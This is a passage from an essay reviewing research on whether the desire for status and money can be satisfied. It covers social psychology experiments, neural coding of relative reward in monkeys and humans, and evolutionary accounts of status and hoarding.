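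That explanation is compatible with Maslow's idea that a need weakens as it is met. Suppose the strength of a motive is the value of a goal multiplied by the perceived chance of reaching it. If a junior employee values high standing at 10 and sees a 20 percent chance of reaching it, the motive has a strength of 2. Success might lower the value to 6, because the need is partly met, and raise the perceived chance to 70 percent. The motive's strength would then be 4.2, more than twice what it was, even though the employee needs status less.

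Zhechen Wang, Jolanda Jetten and Niklas Steffens found a similar pattern for social class in *The more you have, the more you want?* (2020). Wang describes the studies in *More you have more you want*, written for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Among more than 1,000 Americans, those with higher incomes and higher social class agreed more with statements such as "I want to have lots of money". The same was true of more than 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions.

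To test whether having more causes people to want more, the researchers asked participants to imagine a new life in a society called Bimboola. Those assigned to the wealthy group chose among mansions, sports cars and luxury holidays. The others chose among shabby houses and old cars, and could take a half-day of window-shopping as their holiday. Participants in the wealthy group then expressed a stronger desire for wealth and were more likely to say that their wealth defined who they were.

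Imagining being wealthy for a few minutes may reveal more about how people think the rich behave than about what wealth does to them. The questions are also ambiguous, because a rich person who agrees with "I would like to be wealthy" may only want to stay rich. Bain and Bongiorno's lottery avoided this problem by asking people to choose an amount, and socioeconomic status had little to do with who chose the $100 billion. Higher-class people may well care more about being rich and still have a limit to how much they want, no higher than other people's.

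The desire for status also responds to how unequal a society is. *Economic inequality fuels desire for wealth and status, reveals global study* (Lubag, 2024) describes later work in which the same three researchers varied how unequal an imagined society was, and also compared 73 countries. People in every class wanted wealth and status more when inequality was greater. Poorer people's reasons were more about improving themselves, while richer people's were more about how they compared with others. Unequal countries differ from equal ones in many other ways, but the experiments found the same pattern. One plausible reason is that moving up or down the social ladder changes a person's life more in an unequal society. If so, people there could strive harder for status without being any harder to satisfy.

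### Whether ambition comes first

Outside the laboratory, people at the top may want status more than others do just because ambitious people are more likely to get there. Suppose that half of a company's 100 employees have an ambition of 8 out of 10 and half have an ambition of 4. If the ambitious half win 35 of the 50 senior posts, average ambition is 6.8 among the senior staff and 5.2 among the rest, although nobody's ambition has changed.

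Ambition probably helps people gain status. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* reports six studies in which a desire for status made people overconfident, and overconfident people gained status because they seemed competent. But *Be careful what you wish for* finds that groups give less status to people who seem to want it, perhaps because they look less willing to help. This need for discretion probably weakens the selection of ambitious people into high-status positions.

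*Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* found that people of higher class generally pursued their goals more persistently and felt more entitled, though in Switzerland they felt less entitled. Higher class may produce these traits, or the traits may help people reach a higher class. The random assignments by Anderson and colleagues show that status can briefly strengthen the desire for status, but not how much of the difference in ambition between senior and junior people arises that way. To find out, researchers would have to measure ambition before and after promotions that people won partly by luck, and follow the winners for years.

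### People who settle for less

Some evidence, however, suggests that the desire for status can be satisfied. PsyPost's *Who likes bling the answer relates to social status* describes an experiment in which people who imagined being a janitor rated high-status products more favourably than people who imagined being a brain surgeon. Maslow would predict this, since a brain surgeon's job may already bring enough respect. But surgeons may instead be indifferent to such products because they look for respect from other surgeons, who aren't impressed by jewellery.

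Many people also choose a low or middling rank. In *The Origins of Deference* (2012), Cameron Anderson, Robb Willer and colleagues found that nearly everyone wanted respect, but people who thought they contributed less to a group preferred a lower rank. These people believed the others expected this of them. Anderson and Hildreth later objected that the earlier studies had measured the rank people felt obliged to take rather than the one they wanted.

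The objection has some force, because claiming too high a rank is risky. *Is Deference the Price of Being Reasonable?* (2017) notes that group members who refuse to defer when others think little of their abilities face criticism and rejection. A new employee who lets others run the meeting may still welcome more status, just as the worker who goes home at six would still accept a raise. But people give up the pursuit of status so readily when the risk rises that their desire for it isn't overwhelming.

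Promotion can also lower a person's status among their peers, as when the best engineer in a team becomes the least experienced of the managers. Herbert Marsh and Kit-Tai Hau's *Big-Fish–Little-Pond Effect on Academic Self-Concept* (2003), a study of more than 100,000 students in 26 countries, found that equally able students thought less of their academic ability when their schoolmates were more able. Someone who always wants the respect of the people around them, and who joins a more accomplished group after each success, will have too little of it after each move. This can look like insatiable ambition, even if the same person might have been content to remain the best engineer.

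### Having enough company

Experiments on belonging show how people behave when a social motive is satiated. In *Satiated With Belongingness?* (2008), Nathan DeWall, Roy Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs made some people feel accepted and others feel rejected, then gave them tasks that took self-control. Rejected people usually did badly. But when the researchers described the task as a sign of how well a person gets along with others, rejected people did well and accepted people did badly. Offering accepted people money restored their performance, so they had been able to do the task but had lacked a reason to try.

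These experiments measured effort rather than the wish for company itself. Jon Maner and colleagues measured that wish more directly in *Does Social Exclusion Motivate Interpersonal Reconnection?* (2007), which found that excluded people were more interested than others in making friends and working with other people. Like hunger, the wish for company is satisfied only temporarily.

In the comparable experiments on status, people who received status wanted it more. The tasks and measures differed, so the contrast isn't exact, but there is good reason to expect one. A person with several close friends is in little danger of being alone, so another friend adds little safety. High status doesn't give that protection, because others can still overtake the person who has it.

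### Self-esteem as a gauge

Two theories hold that self-esteem tracks a person's social position, but they imply different points at which people would stop trying to improve it. The psychologist Mark Leary and colleagues proposed in 1995 that self-esteem works like a fuel gauge for acceptance. Rejection lowers self-esteem, which prompts people to repair their relationships, much as a low needle prompts a driver to look for petrol. The theory implies that people need only enough acceptance to be safe from exclusion, and can then attend to other things.

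Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2021) tested hierometer theory in five studies with 2,018 people. According to this theory, self-esteem tracks a person's standing in the social hierarchy and influences how boldly they compete. Someone with high standing can more safely assert themselves, while someone with low standing does better to avoid challenges they would probably lose.

A low reading on the first gauge makes people try harder, as a cold room makes a thermostat turn on the heating. But a low reading on the second makes them hold back, and a high one encourages them to go further. The position a person aims for therefore rises and falls with the one they have, so there is no fixed set-point. This would explain both why high status strengthens the motive and why people who think they contribute little settle for less. The main difficulty is that the imaginary janitors liked status symbols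 more, when this account implies they should have lost interest.

A study by Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) bears on whether people have a target level of status, beyond which more is useless to them. People who saw themselves as having high status had better psychological health, while people who aspired to high status had worse. If people had such targets, status should matter less to those with modest aspirations, because they reach their targets sooner. The researchers looked for this interaction between perceived status and aspirations and found none. This counts against a plateau at the level people aspire to, but few participants may have had more status than they wanted, which would have made a plateau hard to detect.

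### Keeping a position

People can't save up respect the way they save money. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Narcissists, Social Status Overshadows All* reports that Stathis Grapsas and colleagues argue people can satisfy the desire for status only briefly, because hierarchies change and even those near the top must keep working to hold their place.

Suppose a surgeon's reputation fades by a tenth each year unless new successes replace the loss. A surgeon with a reputation of 40 has to gain 4 a year to stay level, and one with a reputation of 80 has to gain 8. Even if neither wants to rise further, the need for new successes keeps coming back, as thirst does, and the more eminent surgeon has to work twice as hard to meet it.

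*Rising Stars and Sinking Ships* reports five studies in which people gave more status to a person, product or institution that had risen to a given rank than to one that had fallen to it, because they expected the one that had risen to keep rising. Someone who stops rising may therefore lose some of the respect they got for seeming to be on the way up. Fear of losing status also makes people work harder for it. *Economic Inequality Increases the Preference for Status Consumption* notes that people at the top suffer from status anxiety too, because they are afraid of falling.

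If much of people's effort goes into defending their status, they should relax after winning an honour that nobody can take away. The evidence in Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate's *Superstar CEOs* (2009) is mixed. After chief executives won awards from the business press, their companies did worse, while the executives spent more time writing books and sitting on other companies' boards. They seem to have shifted some of their effort to other ways of winning admiration.

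The Fields Medal offers a clearer case, because it is the most famous prize in mathematics and winners keep it for life. *Prizes and Productivity* (2015), by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, compares medallists with similarly brilliant contenders who didn't win. The two groups published at about the same rate until the award. Afterwards the medallists published less, partly because they began to explore unfamiliar subjects. Papers in a new subject take longer to write, and a mathematician who still had a reputation to protect would have more to lose by attempting them.

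## How the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex code relative reward

How people feel about their income or status depends partly on what others have, and many brain cells also respond to a reward by comparing it with others. The same sip of juice can produce a strong or weak response, depending on what else the animal might have got. This looks like a physical explanation for why people never have enough, because a reward that seems large today will seem small once bigger ones are available.

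Most of the evidence comes from the striatum, deep in the forebrain, and the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex disrupts choice. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) describes patients with such damage who, more often than other people, preferred food A to B, B to C and C to A. The region also helps animals act on fullness. Monkeys normally avoid a food they have just eaten their fill of, but after losing this region they adjust their choices much less, even though they still become full.

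### Spikes and blood oxygen

Researchers record from a single neuron by lowering a fine electrode into an animal's brain and counting the electrical pulses, or spikes, that the cell fires. The method is precise to about a thousandth of a second, but it covers few cells, usually in two or three highly trained monkeys.

Researchers study people mostly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen. Blood flow to an area rises a few seconds after its neurons become more active, so fMRI detects neural activity only indirectly. Each point in the image also averages many thousands of neurons. If half of them fire more for a better reward and half fire less, the average may not change. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai add that the signal from the central orbitofrontal cortex is often weak or distorted, so a scan that shows no response there is poor evidence that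 the neurons didn't respond.

### Why a neuron would rescale

A house may be worth a hundred thousand times as much as an ice cream, but a neuron can fire only about 500 times per second (Bhandari, 2017, *Penny-wise, pound-foolish decisions explained by neurons' firing*). A neuron with one fixed scale for everything would barely respond to an ice cream, and its firing wouldn't distinguish a good one from a bad one. The efficient-coding argument, which goes back to Horace Barlow's 1961 work on the senses, is that neurons should fit their limited range of firing rates to the signals at hand.

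One way to do this is range adaptation:

code = (V − Vmin) / (Vmax − Vmin).

Here V is the value of a reward, and Vmin and Vmax are the lowest and highest values in the current setting. The code for a reward of 2 is 0.5 when rewards run from 0 to 4, but only 0.1 when they run from 0 to 20. If the neuron's maximum firing rate is 50 spikes per second, its response to the same reward falls from 25 spikes per second to 5.

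This helps the animal tell similar rewards apart. Spike counts vary from moment to moment, so an animal that compares rewards by counting spikes will sometimes pick the wrong one. Suppose the counts vary as much as those of randomly timed events, and the animal compares one second of firing for each reward. On the narrow scale, rewards of 2 and 3 produce about 25 and 37.5 spikes, and the animal picks the larger reward about 94 percent of the time. On the wide scale, they produce 5 and 7.5 spikes, and it picks the larger reward only about 76 percent of the time.

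The drawback is that small differences are harder to detect when the range of values is wide. Padoa-Schioppa told Bhandari that this is why car salesmen push upgrades. A $100 radio seems cheap to someone who is already spending $20,000, but expensive to someone who comes back for it later.

Another proposal is divisive normalization, in which the code for a reward is its value divided by the total on offer:

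code = V / (s + sum of the values on offer).

The constant s keeps the code below 1 even with only one option. The table compares the two formulas for a reward of 2, with s = 1 and a range that starts at zero.

| Also on offer | Range adaptation | Divisive normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Adding an option of intermediate value leaves the other options' codes unchanged under range adaptation, because the highest and lowest values stay the same, but lowers them all under divisive normalization. If every value doubles, so that a reward of 4 is offered alongside one of 8, the code for the 4 is still 0.50 under range adaptation and rises only to 0.31 under divisive normalization. Both formulas therefore resemble the relative-income view of happiness, which holds that raising everyone's income makes nobody happier.

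### Monkeys with raisins, apples and juice

In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz looked for relative coding in the orbitofrontal cortex of two macaques. In choice tests, the monkeys preferred raisins to apple and apple to cereal at least nine times in ten. During the recordings, each block of trials used only two of the foods, and a picture on each trial showed which one the monkey would receive. One neuron fired before a piece of apple arrived when the block paired apple with cereal, but not when it paired apple with raisins. Of the 65 neurons that distinguished between foods, 40 fired in a way that depended on which two foods were in the block.

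Tremblay and Schultz concluded that the neurons reflect relative preference, which would make their code similar to the formula for income rank. But range adaptation predicts the same result. With two foods in a block, the better one is both first in rank and at the top of the range, so both accounts give it a code of 1 and the worse one a code of 0. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai think range adaptation is the better interpretation.

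Cromwell, Hassani and Schultz (2005), in *Relative reward processing in primate striatum*, ran a similar task with three monkeys, using different juices or different amounts of one juice. Of 185 striatal neurons, 79 (43 percent) responded differently to the same reward when the alternative changed. They looked more closely at 20 of the 79, and in 12 of these the response to a middling reward depended on whether the alternative was better or worse.

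But more than half of the 185 neurons showed no significant effect of the alternative. More firing also doesn't simply mean more reward, because 27 of the 79 neurons fired more for preferred rewards and 26 fired more for less preferred ones. The monkeys' reaction times, licking and errors differed significantly in only 12 of the 79 comparisons, so a large change in a neuron's response to a reward needn't mean a large change in how much the animal wants it.

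Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, seemed to find the opposite. Their monkeys chose between pairs of juices, and a neuron's response to one juice usually didn't depend on which other juice was available. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) uses the analogy of a neuron that responds equally to steak whether the alternative is salmon or lobster.

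This property, called menu invariance, could explain why people's choices are usually consistent. Someone who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon normally prefers lobster to salmon, which follows if each dish has a fixed value. If lobster lost value whenever salmon was on the menu, the same person might choose salmon over lobster, and their preferences would be circular, as they were for some of the patients with brain damage.

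In 2009 Padoa-Schioppa tested what happens when the amounts on offer change. In slides for a talk the next year, Padoa-Schioppa (2010) summarised 937 responses to offers of juice with the formula

firing rate = c₀ + Δ × V / ΔV,

where c₀ is the neuron's baseline rate, Δ is the most its rate can rise, and ΔV is the range of values on offer. Take a neuron with a baseline of 5 spikes per second that can rise by 20. An offer worth 2 makes it fire at 25 spikes per second when offers run from 0 to 2, but at only 9 when they run from 0 to 10. In the recordings ΔV varied from 2 to 10, and the neurons used about the same span of firing rates throughout.

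### How menu invariance and range adaptation fit together

A menu is what an animal can choose between on a single trial, while a range is the spread of rewards it meets over many trials. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed the pairs of juices at random, so a monkey might choose between apple and grape juice on one trial and between apple juice and water on the next. The amounts of apple juice covered the same range all session, so a neuron that responds to apple juice had no new range to adapt to. The experiments with food and those in the striatum kept the same two rewards together for a whole block, so changing the alternative also changed the range.

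Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that neurons adapt partly from one trial to the next, but seem to need at least 10 to 20 trials to adapt fully. Suppose a neuron codes each reward as a fraction of an upper limit, and that limit moves 15 percent of the remaining distance towards a new maximum on each trial. If the largest reward jumps from 4 to 20, the code for a reward of 2 falls from 0.50 to 0.31 after one trial, 0.12 after ten and 0.10 after twenty. *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, a brain-imaging study of how people value bundles of goods, notes that earlier experiments found relative coding when the range changed between blocks of trials, presumably because the code adapts gradually.

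Some effects of the available options are much faster. *Transforming absolute value to categorical choice in primate superior colliculus during value-based decision making* examined a midbrain region that helps direct the eyes. Just after a monkey looked at an item, activity there depended on the other items available, but later in the same look it no longer did. An experimenter could therefore classify the same neurons as coding relative or absolute value, depending on which fraction of a second they analysed.

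A newer result casts doubt on menu invariance. Perkins and Rich (2025), in *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values*, showed monkeys options with several attributes, each represented by a separate cue. Orbitofrontal neurons responded to the value of whichever attribute the monkey was looking at, independently of the option's other attributes. If this happens in most choices, these neurons may not encode a single stable value for a steak, and the consistency of people's choices would need another explanation.

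### Adaptation that stops halfway

In many experiments, neurons and behaviour adapt only partly to the current range of rewards. *Adaptation of utility functions to reward distribution in rhesus monkeys* reports that monkeys valued juice partly relative to the other amounts in the block, and that neurons in their orbitofrontal cortex adapted to a similar degree. The wider range of rewards the monkeys had received in the past still had some influence.

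A mixture of two scales describes this well:

code = (1 − w) × place in the overall range + w × place in the current range.

*A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* uses a formula of this kind to model how people learn values. Suppose all the rewards a person has encountered range from 0 to 20, the current ones range from 0 to 4, and w is one half. A reward of 2 is then coded as 0.3, halfway between 0.1, its position in the full range, and 0.5, its position in the current range.

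Now suppose the person's reward and the current range both grow fivefold, so that they get 10 out of a possible 20. With full adaptation the code stays at 0.5, so they gain nothing. With partial adaptation it rises from 0.3 to 0.5. This fits the lasting satisfaction of the Swedish lottery winners, although a neuron's adaptation over twenty trials is very different from a person's over twenty years.

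### Pay, praise and rank in the scanner

The brain's responses to money also adapt to the range of values on offer. In *BOLD Subjective Value Signals Exhibit Robust Range Adaptation*, people chose between a fixed payment now and various later payments. The values of the later payments covered a narrow range in one condition and a wide range in the other. Activity in the ventral striatum and several other regions followed the value of the payments, and the results fitted the prediction that the same increase in value changes activity less when the range is wide.

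For people, the context of a reward can also include what someone else gets. In *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum* (2007), Klaus Fliessbach and colleagues placed pairs of men in adjacent scanners. Both men estimated the number of dots on a screen, then learned whether each was right and how much each had earned. According to HealthDay's *Social Comparison Important in Brain's Reward Processing*, the men in the 19 pairs showed a stronger response in the ventral striatum when they earned more than their partners, whatever the absolute amount.

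Boyce and colleagues relied on brain responses like these to argue that people with a low income rank really do feel worse. The scans show that a comparison affects the brain within seconds, and they don't depend on the men reporting how satisfied they are. But activity in the ventral striatum isn't a direct measure of feeling, so the scans support the argument without settling it.

Other people's losses also affect activity in the striatum. In *The envious brain* (2010), people who lost money and learned that someone else had lost more could show about as much activity in the ventral striatum as people who had gained money. *Medial prefrontal cortex and striatum mediate the influence of social comparison* found that winning more than someone else activated the striatum more than winning alone did.

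But being behind may matter more than being ahead. When Fliessbach's group later paid two people unequally for equally good work, the ventral striatum was less active in people who got the smaller share, but getting the larger share had no such effect. The Californian university employees showed the same asymmetry when they learned their colleagues' pay. If the main problem is being paid less than others, equal pay should solve it.

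Keise Izuma and colleagues compared money with reputation in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008). In a scanner, 19 people won money in a gambling game and, in a separate session, saw what strangers supposedly thought of them. Money and a good reputation activated some of the same parts of the striatum, which the researchers took as support for a common neural currency. This overlap is weaker support than it seems, because each point in the image covers so many neurons that it could contain separate groups for money and praise.

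*Neural Correlates of Reward Processing* (2025) reports a similar overlap among 20 people. Anticipating either money or a social reward activated the dorsal striatum, the upper part of the striatum. People who especially liked helping and cooperating with others had a stronger response in the left striatum when they expected a social reward, so the overlap doesn't mean everyone values the two equally.

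NIMH's *Human Brain Appears "Hard-Wired" for Hierarchy* (2008) describes a larger imaging experiment, on rank, in which Caroline Zink and colleagues had 72 people play a computer game for money. The researchers assigned each person a rank, supposedly based on skill, and showed them the scores of a better and a worse player, both simulated. Participants knew that the other players' scores didn't affect their winnings and had been told to ignore them. Even so, the ventral striatum responded as strongly to a possible change in rank as to money.

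This is some evidence that rank matters to people even when it brings no material benefit, which the experiments on the desire for status had trouble showing. But rank usually brings benefits outside the laboratory, and people may have learned to care about it for that reason. The response occurred for possible falls in rank as well as rises, so it may signal that an event is important rather than pleasant.

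In the same experiment, people who were happier at the top of an unstable hierarchy showed more activity in brain areas linked with emotional pain when they were about to lose their position. This fits the idea that much of the effort people put into status is defensive. It doesn't show that people would want to keep climbing if their position were safe.

Money and food also activate many of the same brain areas. In all the experiments Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review, where people traded money off against foods, other goods, delays or risk, activity in the medial or central orbitofrontal cortex followed the value of the options. In a related experiment, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the activity of orbitofrontal neurons reflected the combined value of the juice and the picture. Guillaume Sescousse and colleagues pooled 87 imaging studies in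 *Processing of primary and secondary rewards* (2013) and found that money, food and erotic pictures all activated a common network that includes the ventral striatum. The front part of the orbitofrontal cortex responded more specifically to money.

### A goal instead of a range

Some effects that look like range adaptation in people may have a different cause. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reanalysed an experiment in which 800 people learned by trial and error how many points symbols gave. One symbol gave 10 points a quarter of the time, but people learned about it alongside a symbol that gave 10 points three-quarters of the time. In another pair, the better symbol gave 1 point three-quarters of the time. When people later chose between the worse 10-point symbol and the better 1-point symbol, they took the 10-point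 symbol only 42 percent of the time, although it averaged 2.5 points and the other 0.75.

*Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning at the cost of irrational preferences* had explained similar mistakes in 2018 partly by range adaptation. Molinaro and Collins proposed instead that people get an internal reward for reaching their goal, which in these tasks is to pick the best option available:

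reward = ω × goal reached + (1 − ω) × points.

"Goal reached" is 1 if the person picked the best option and 0 if not. Points are on the same scale, and ω is the weight on the goal. The 1-point symbol seems valuable because choosing it usually meant reaching the goal.

An experiment to distinguish between the two explanations used two sets of three symbols, which paid about 14, 50 and 86 points. Both sets had the same range, so under range adaptation the two 50-point symbols should seem equally good. But during training, one of them often appeared with only the 14-point symbol and was then the best choice, while the other often appeared with only the 86-point symbol and was never the best choice.

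The goal formula therefore predicts that people will value two 50-point symbols differently. If ω is one half and 50 points count as 0.5, a 50-point symbol is worth 0.75 when it is the best option and 0.25 when it isn't. The first symbol was the best option in half of its appearances, so its value averages 0.5, while the second was never the best and stays at 0.25. When people later chose between the two, they picked the first 76 percent of the time. They also rated it at 56 points on average, compared with 39 for the second.

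Participants might have treated each pair of symbols as a separate setting with its own range, in which case range adaptation would make the same prediction. Molinaro and Collins therefore ran a version in which the unavailable symbol stayed on the screen with its outcome visible, and got the same result. In one of the older data sets, though, range adaptation fitted slightly more people than their model did. They also note that divisive normalization has explained choices in such tasks less well than range adaptation.

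More recently, *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* considered a simpler possibility, that people tend to repeat choices they have often made. This could partly explain why people preferred the symbol that had often been best, since they had picked it many times, but it doesn't so easily explain why they also rated it higher. In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025) asked people, before they made any choices, to report the values they had learned. Context had already distorted those values, so at least some of the distortion arises during learning.

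If goals are part of the explanation, someone who picks the best available option gets the full internal reward, and a larger prize increases the total reward only through its extra points. Molinaro and Collins connect this with the homeostatic model by suggesting that people may set themselves targets, such as finishing a marathon, much as the body has set-points. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* treats such goals as a third class of reward, beside primary and learned rewards. But the best available option changes whenever a better one appears, so whether a person with this kind of goal ever has enough depends on whether better options keep arriving.

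### Whether relative coding makes a motive endless

Rescaling explains why a reward that used to produce a strong response comes to produce a weak one, but it doesn't imply that the person will try to get more. A weaker response to a $1,000 bonus could make someone work harder for a bigger bonus or care less about bonuses.

Relative coding produces an endless pursuit only if the person aims for a certain coded level of reward and the range keeps growing as they succeed. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 5, and someone who gets 4, coded as 0.8, wants to reach 0.9. If the range stays the same, they stop at 4.5. But if the promotion that brings them to 4.5 also puts them among people who get up to 10, their code falls to 0.45, and they now need 9. The pursuit continues because each success puts them among people who get more, not because of rescaling alone.

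Rescaling can also make people content with less. The brain codes a reward of 4 as 1 when the maximum is 4, but a reward of 10 as 0.5 when the maximum is 20. If a person's brain adapted fully, moving to a poorer neighbourhood could satisfy them as much as getting rich.

A change in neurons' firing also doesn't always change what an animal wants. Rustichini, Conen and colleagues tested this in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017), using monkeys that chose between two juices, A and B. Suppose offers of A run from 0 to 2 drops and offers of B from 0 to 5. If neurons code each offer as a fraction of its range, one drop of A has the same code, 0.5, as 2.5 drops of B. If offers of B now run from 0 to 10, one drop of A matches 5 drops of B, so a monkey that only compared firing rates would demand twice as much B for a drop of A.

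The researchers halved or doubled the range of one juice in each of 220 sessions. Uncorrected rescaling should have changed the monkeys' exchange rate by a factor of 2 between the two blocks of each session, but the average ratio of the two rates was 1.006. Rustichini and colleagues conclude that later stages of the decision circuit correct for the rescaling. They also show mathematically that rescaling with this correction maximizes the animal's reward by reducing choice errors. On this account, relative coding lets the brain measure value accurately with limited capacity, without changing the animal's preferences.

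*Motivation to exert effort dynamically adapts to reward context and environmental controllability* reports a similar result in people deciding whether to do mental arithmetic for rewards. When rewards were generally low, the odds that participants would work for a small reward were 0.40 times the odds for a large one. When rewards were generally high, the ratio was 0.58, so the size of each reward mattered less. Participants' overall willingness to work did not reliably differ between the two settings.

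The strongest evidence against inferring insatiability from relative coding is that monkeys stop wanting juice once they have drunk enough, even though their neurons code it relative to other juice. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex during multicomponent economic choice*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) gave monkeys choices between bundles of two rewards that lost their appeal at different speeds as the animals consumed them. The monkeys' choices and the responses of their orbitofrontal neurons shifted accordingly. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes earlier experiments in which neurons responded less to the smell associated with a juice after the animal had drunk its fill.

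Relative coding is therefore compatible with satiation, and it can't by itself explain why money differs from juice. Brain imaging also shows overlapping responses to money, food and praise. If the ventral striatum responds to all three, its response doesn't explain why people can have enough food but not enough money.

Brain imaging is also badly suited to showing that a motive never satiates, because an average response can hide people who are satiated. If the average response to winning €10 is 1 unit, everyone may have responded by 1, or a third of the participants may have had enough money and not responded at all while the rest responded by 1.5. Researchers could look for satiated people in the individual data, but a study with 19 or 20 participants would include few of them.

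A bigger problem is that participants in these experiments win only small amounts over an hour or two, which nobody expects to satisfy them. Scanning hungry people during their first few bites of dinner would also show a strong response to food and no sign of it ending. Experimenters can record a monkey's neurons while it drinks until it stops, but no laboratory can afford to pay people until they want no more money.

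## Whether human non-satiation is evolved or learned

Monkeys share some of the mechanisms humans use to compare rewards, so those mechanisms are far older than money. But the endless pursuit of money and rank could still be either inherited or learned.

On the rank account, natural selection gave people an open-ended desire for standing, because those who outranked others left more surviving children. On the comparison account, selection gave people a general tendency to judge every outcome, including money and rank, against a moving benchmark. On the learning account, people acquire open-ended wants from money, storage, markets and advertising.

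| | Rank account | Comparison account | Learning account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societies without money | People still compete for standing | People compare whatever matters locally | Most people have limited wants |
| Young children | They want to be ahead of others | They mind getting less than others, or less than before | They want more and more only after meeting money and adverts |
| Someone improving alone | Little satisfaction without overtaking anyone | Satisfaction until the benchmark catches up | Depends on what they have learned to want |

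### Status and surviving children

The rank account needs evidence that high standing led to more descendants. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies. It left out industrial societies, where contraception and modern medicine could hide the link. Status was measured by strength or size, hunting skill, wealth, or political influence, and measures of reproductive success included the number of wives, births and surviving children.

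The average correlation between men's status and reproductive success was 0.19. If both measures follow bell curves, the higher-status of two randomly chosen men has greater reproductive success about 56 times in 100. For surviving children alone, the correlation was about 0.30 in societies that allow a man several wives and 0.19 in monogamous ones.

A heritable trait that gives its carriers only 1 percent more surviving children can spread from 1 percent of a population to 99 percent in about 920 generations, or roughly 25,000 years. But the correlation is with the status men have, not how much they want it, and it doesn't show that the desire for status is inherited. Strong, healthy men might have more children for reasons unrelated to ambition. The analysis also left out women. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project* reports that among the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, women's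 competition for status is less overt than men's but just as important.

The data suggest that status mattered even before farming, when people had few possessions to fight over. The association was 0.18 among both foragers and farmers, and 0.17 among people who garden with simple tools. It was 0.29 among herders, but that figure rests on only 15 results. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals* also found, in 90 human populations, that inequality in reproduction varied little with how people got their food. Status doesn't require wealth either. According to *Polygyny without wealth*, popularity in gift-giving games predicted which men had several wives among the BaYaka, central African foragers.

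People might instead have evolved a desire only for children, and had to learn that status helps them have more. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain why this would work badly. Suppose option A produces two children with probability 2/3 and one child otherwise, while option B has the odds reversed. Someone who tries each option once, then sticks with whichever produced more children and tosses a coin if they tie, settles on A only two times in three. Someone born preferring A always chooses it. People have too few children to learn from, whereas an inherited taste reflects the experience of many ancestors. The taste can also persist after it stops being useful, which would explain why people chase status where it no longer leads to larger families.

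Still, selection for status doesn't have to produce an endless desire for it. Suppose each step up in rank gives a man 0.35 extra surviving children, but the fights reduce that gain by 0.1 for the first step, 0.2 for the second, 0.3 for the third and so on. He would leave the most surviving children by stopping after three steps. If new allies halved the losses from fighting, he would do best to climb six. A man with a set-point at the third step would miss this opportunity, while a man who always wants more but dislikes the losses would take it. Where these losses change often, selection could therefore favour an open-ended desire that people act on only when the gain exceeds the loss. Such a man would pass the effort test for satiation, because he stops climbing, but fail the wanting test, because he still wants more.

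### Animals that compete and hoard

Rank matters more to reproduction in other primates than in humans. Von Rueden and Jaeggi put the association between rank and mating success among male nonhuman primates at 0.80, compared with 0.19 for their human measures. Their 0.80 is equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. The comparison is rough, because mating success doesn't measure surviving offspring, but it suggests that a desire for rank could have been useful long before humans existed.

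It is harder to tell from animals whether that desire has a limit. The top male in a group has no higher rank to seek, so most of his efforts look like defence. *Life at the Top* (Gesquiere et al., 2011) found that the highest-ranking males among wild baboons in Kenya had much higher stress hormone levels than the males just below them. Being on top is evidently demanding, but hormone levels can't show whether a male wants to rise further or only to keep his rank.

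Low-ranking animals don't always fight to rise. Marion East and Heribert Hofer found in *Male Spotted Hyenas Queue for Status in Social Groups Dominated by Females* (2001) that males joining a new clan mostly wait their turn, moving up as the males ahead of them die or leave. They may want a higher rank but avoid fighting because it would do them more harm than good, or they may not want higher rank very much.

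Food-hoarding is the closest thing animals have to saving, and in rats it has a limit. Marc Fantino and Michel Cabanac (1980) found that rats carried more food home the further their body weight had fallen, and largely stopped hoarding above a certain weight. This is what we would expect if rats have a set-point for body weight, but some rats hoard blocks of wood, so hoarding can occur without a useful result.

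Some wild animals store more food than they will eat. Stephen Vander Wall and Russell Balda (1977) estimated that a Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, buries two to three times as many pine seeds as it needs for the winter. The surplus makes sense if other animals steal some of the seeds. It is also finite, but the harvest ends when the trees run out of seeds, so nobody knows whether the bird would otherwise have stopped.

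### Why a benchmark would move

In the comparison account, the brain has a limited ability to tell rewards apart, and the question is which scale of value would lead to the fewest mistakes. In one of Robson and Robalino's models, an animal can tell only which of several intervals an outcome falls into, so it has to guess between two outcomes in the same interval.

Suppose a forager's daily harvest is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 kilograms, and she has nine dividing lines for telling harvests apart. They work best at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9 kilograms. Two random harvests then fall in the same interval one time in ten, and she has to guess which is larger. Half of those guesses are wrong, so her error rate is 5 percent. In a bad season, harvests run only from 0 to 1 kilogram. With the old lines she can't tell any of them apart and is wrong half the time, but if the lines move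 to 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, her error rate returns to 5 percent.

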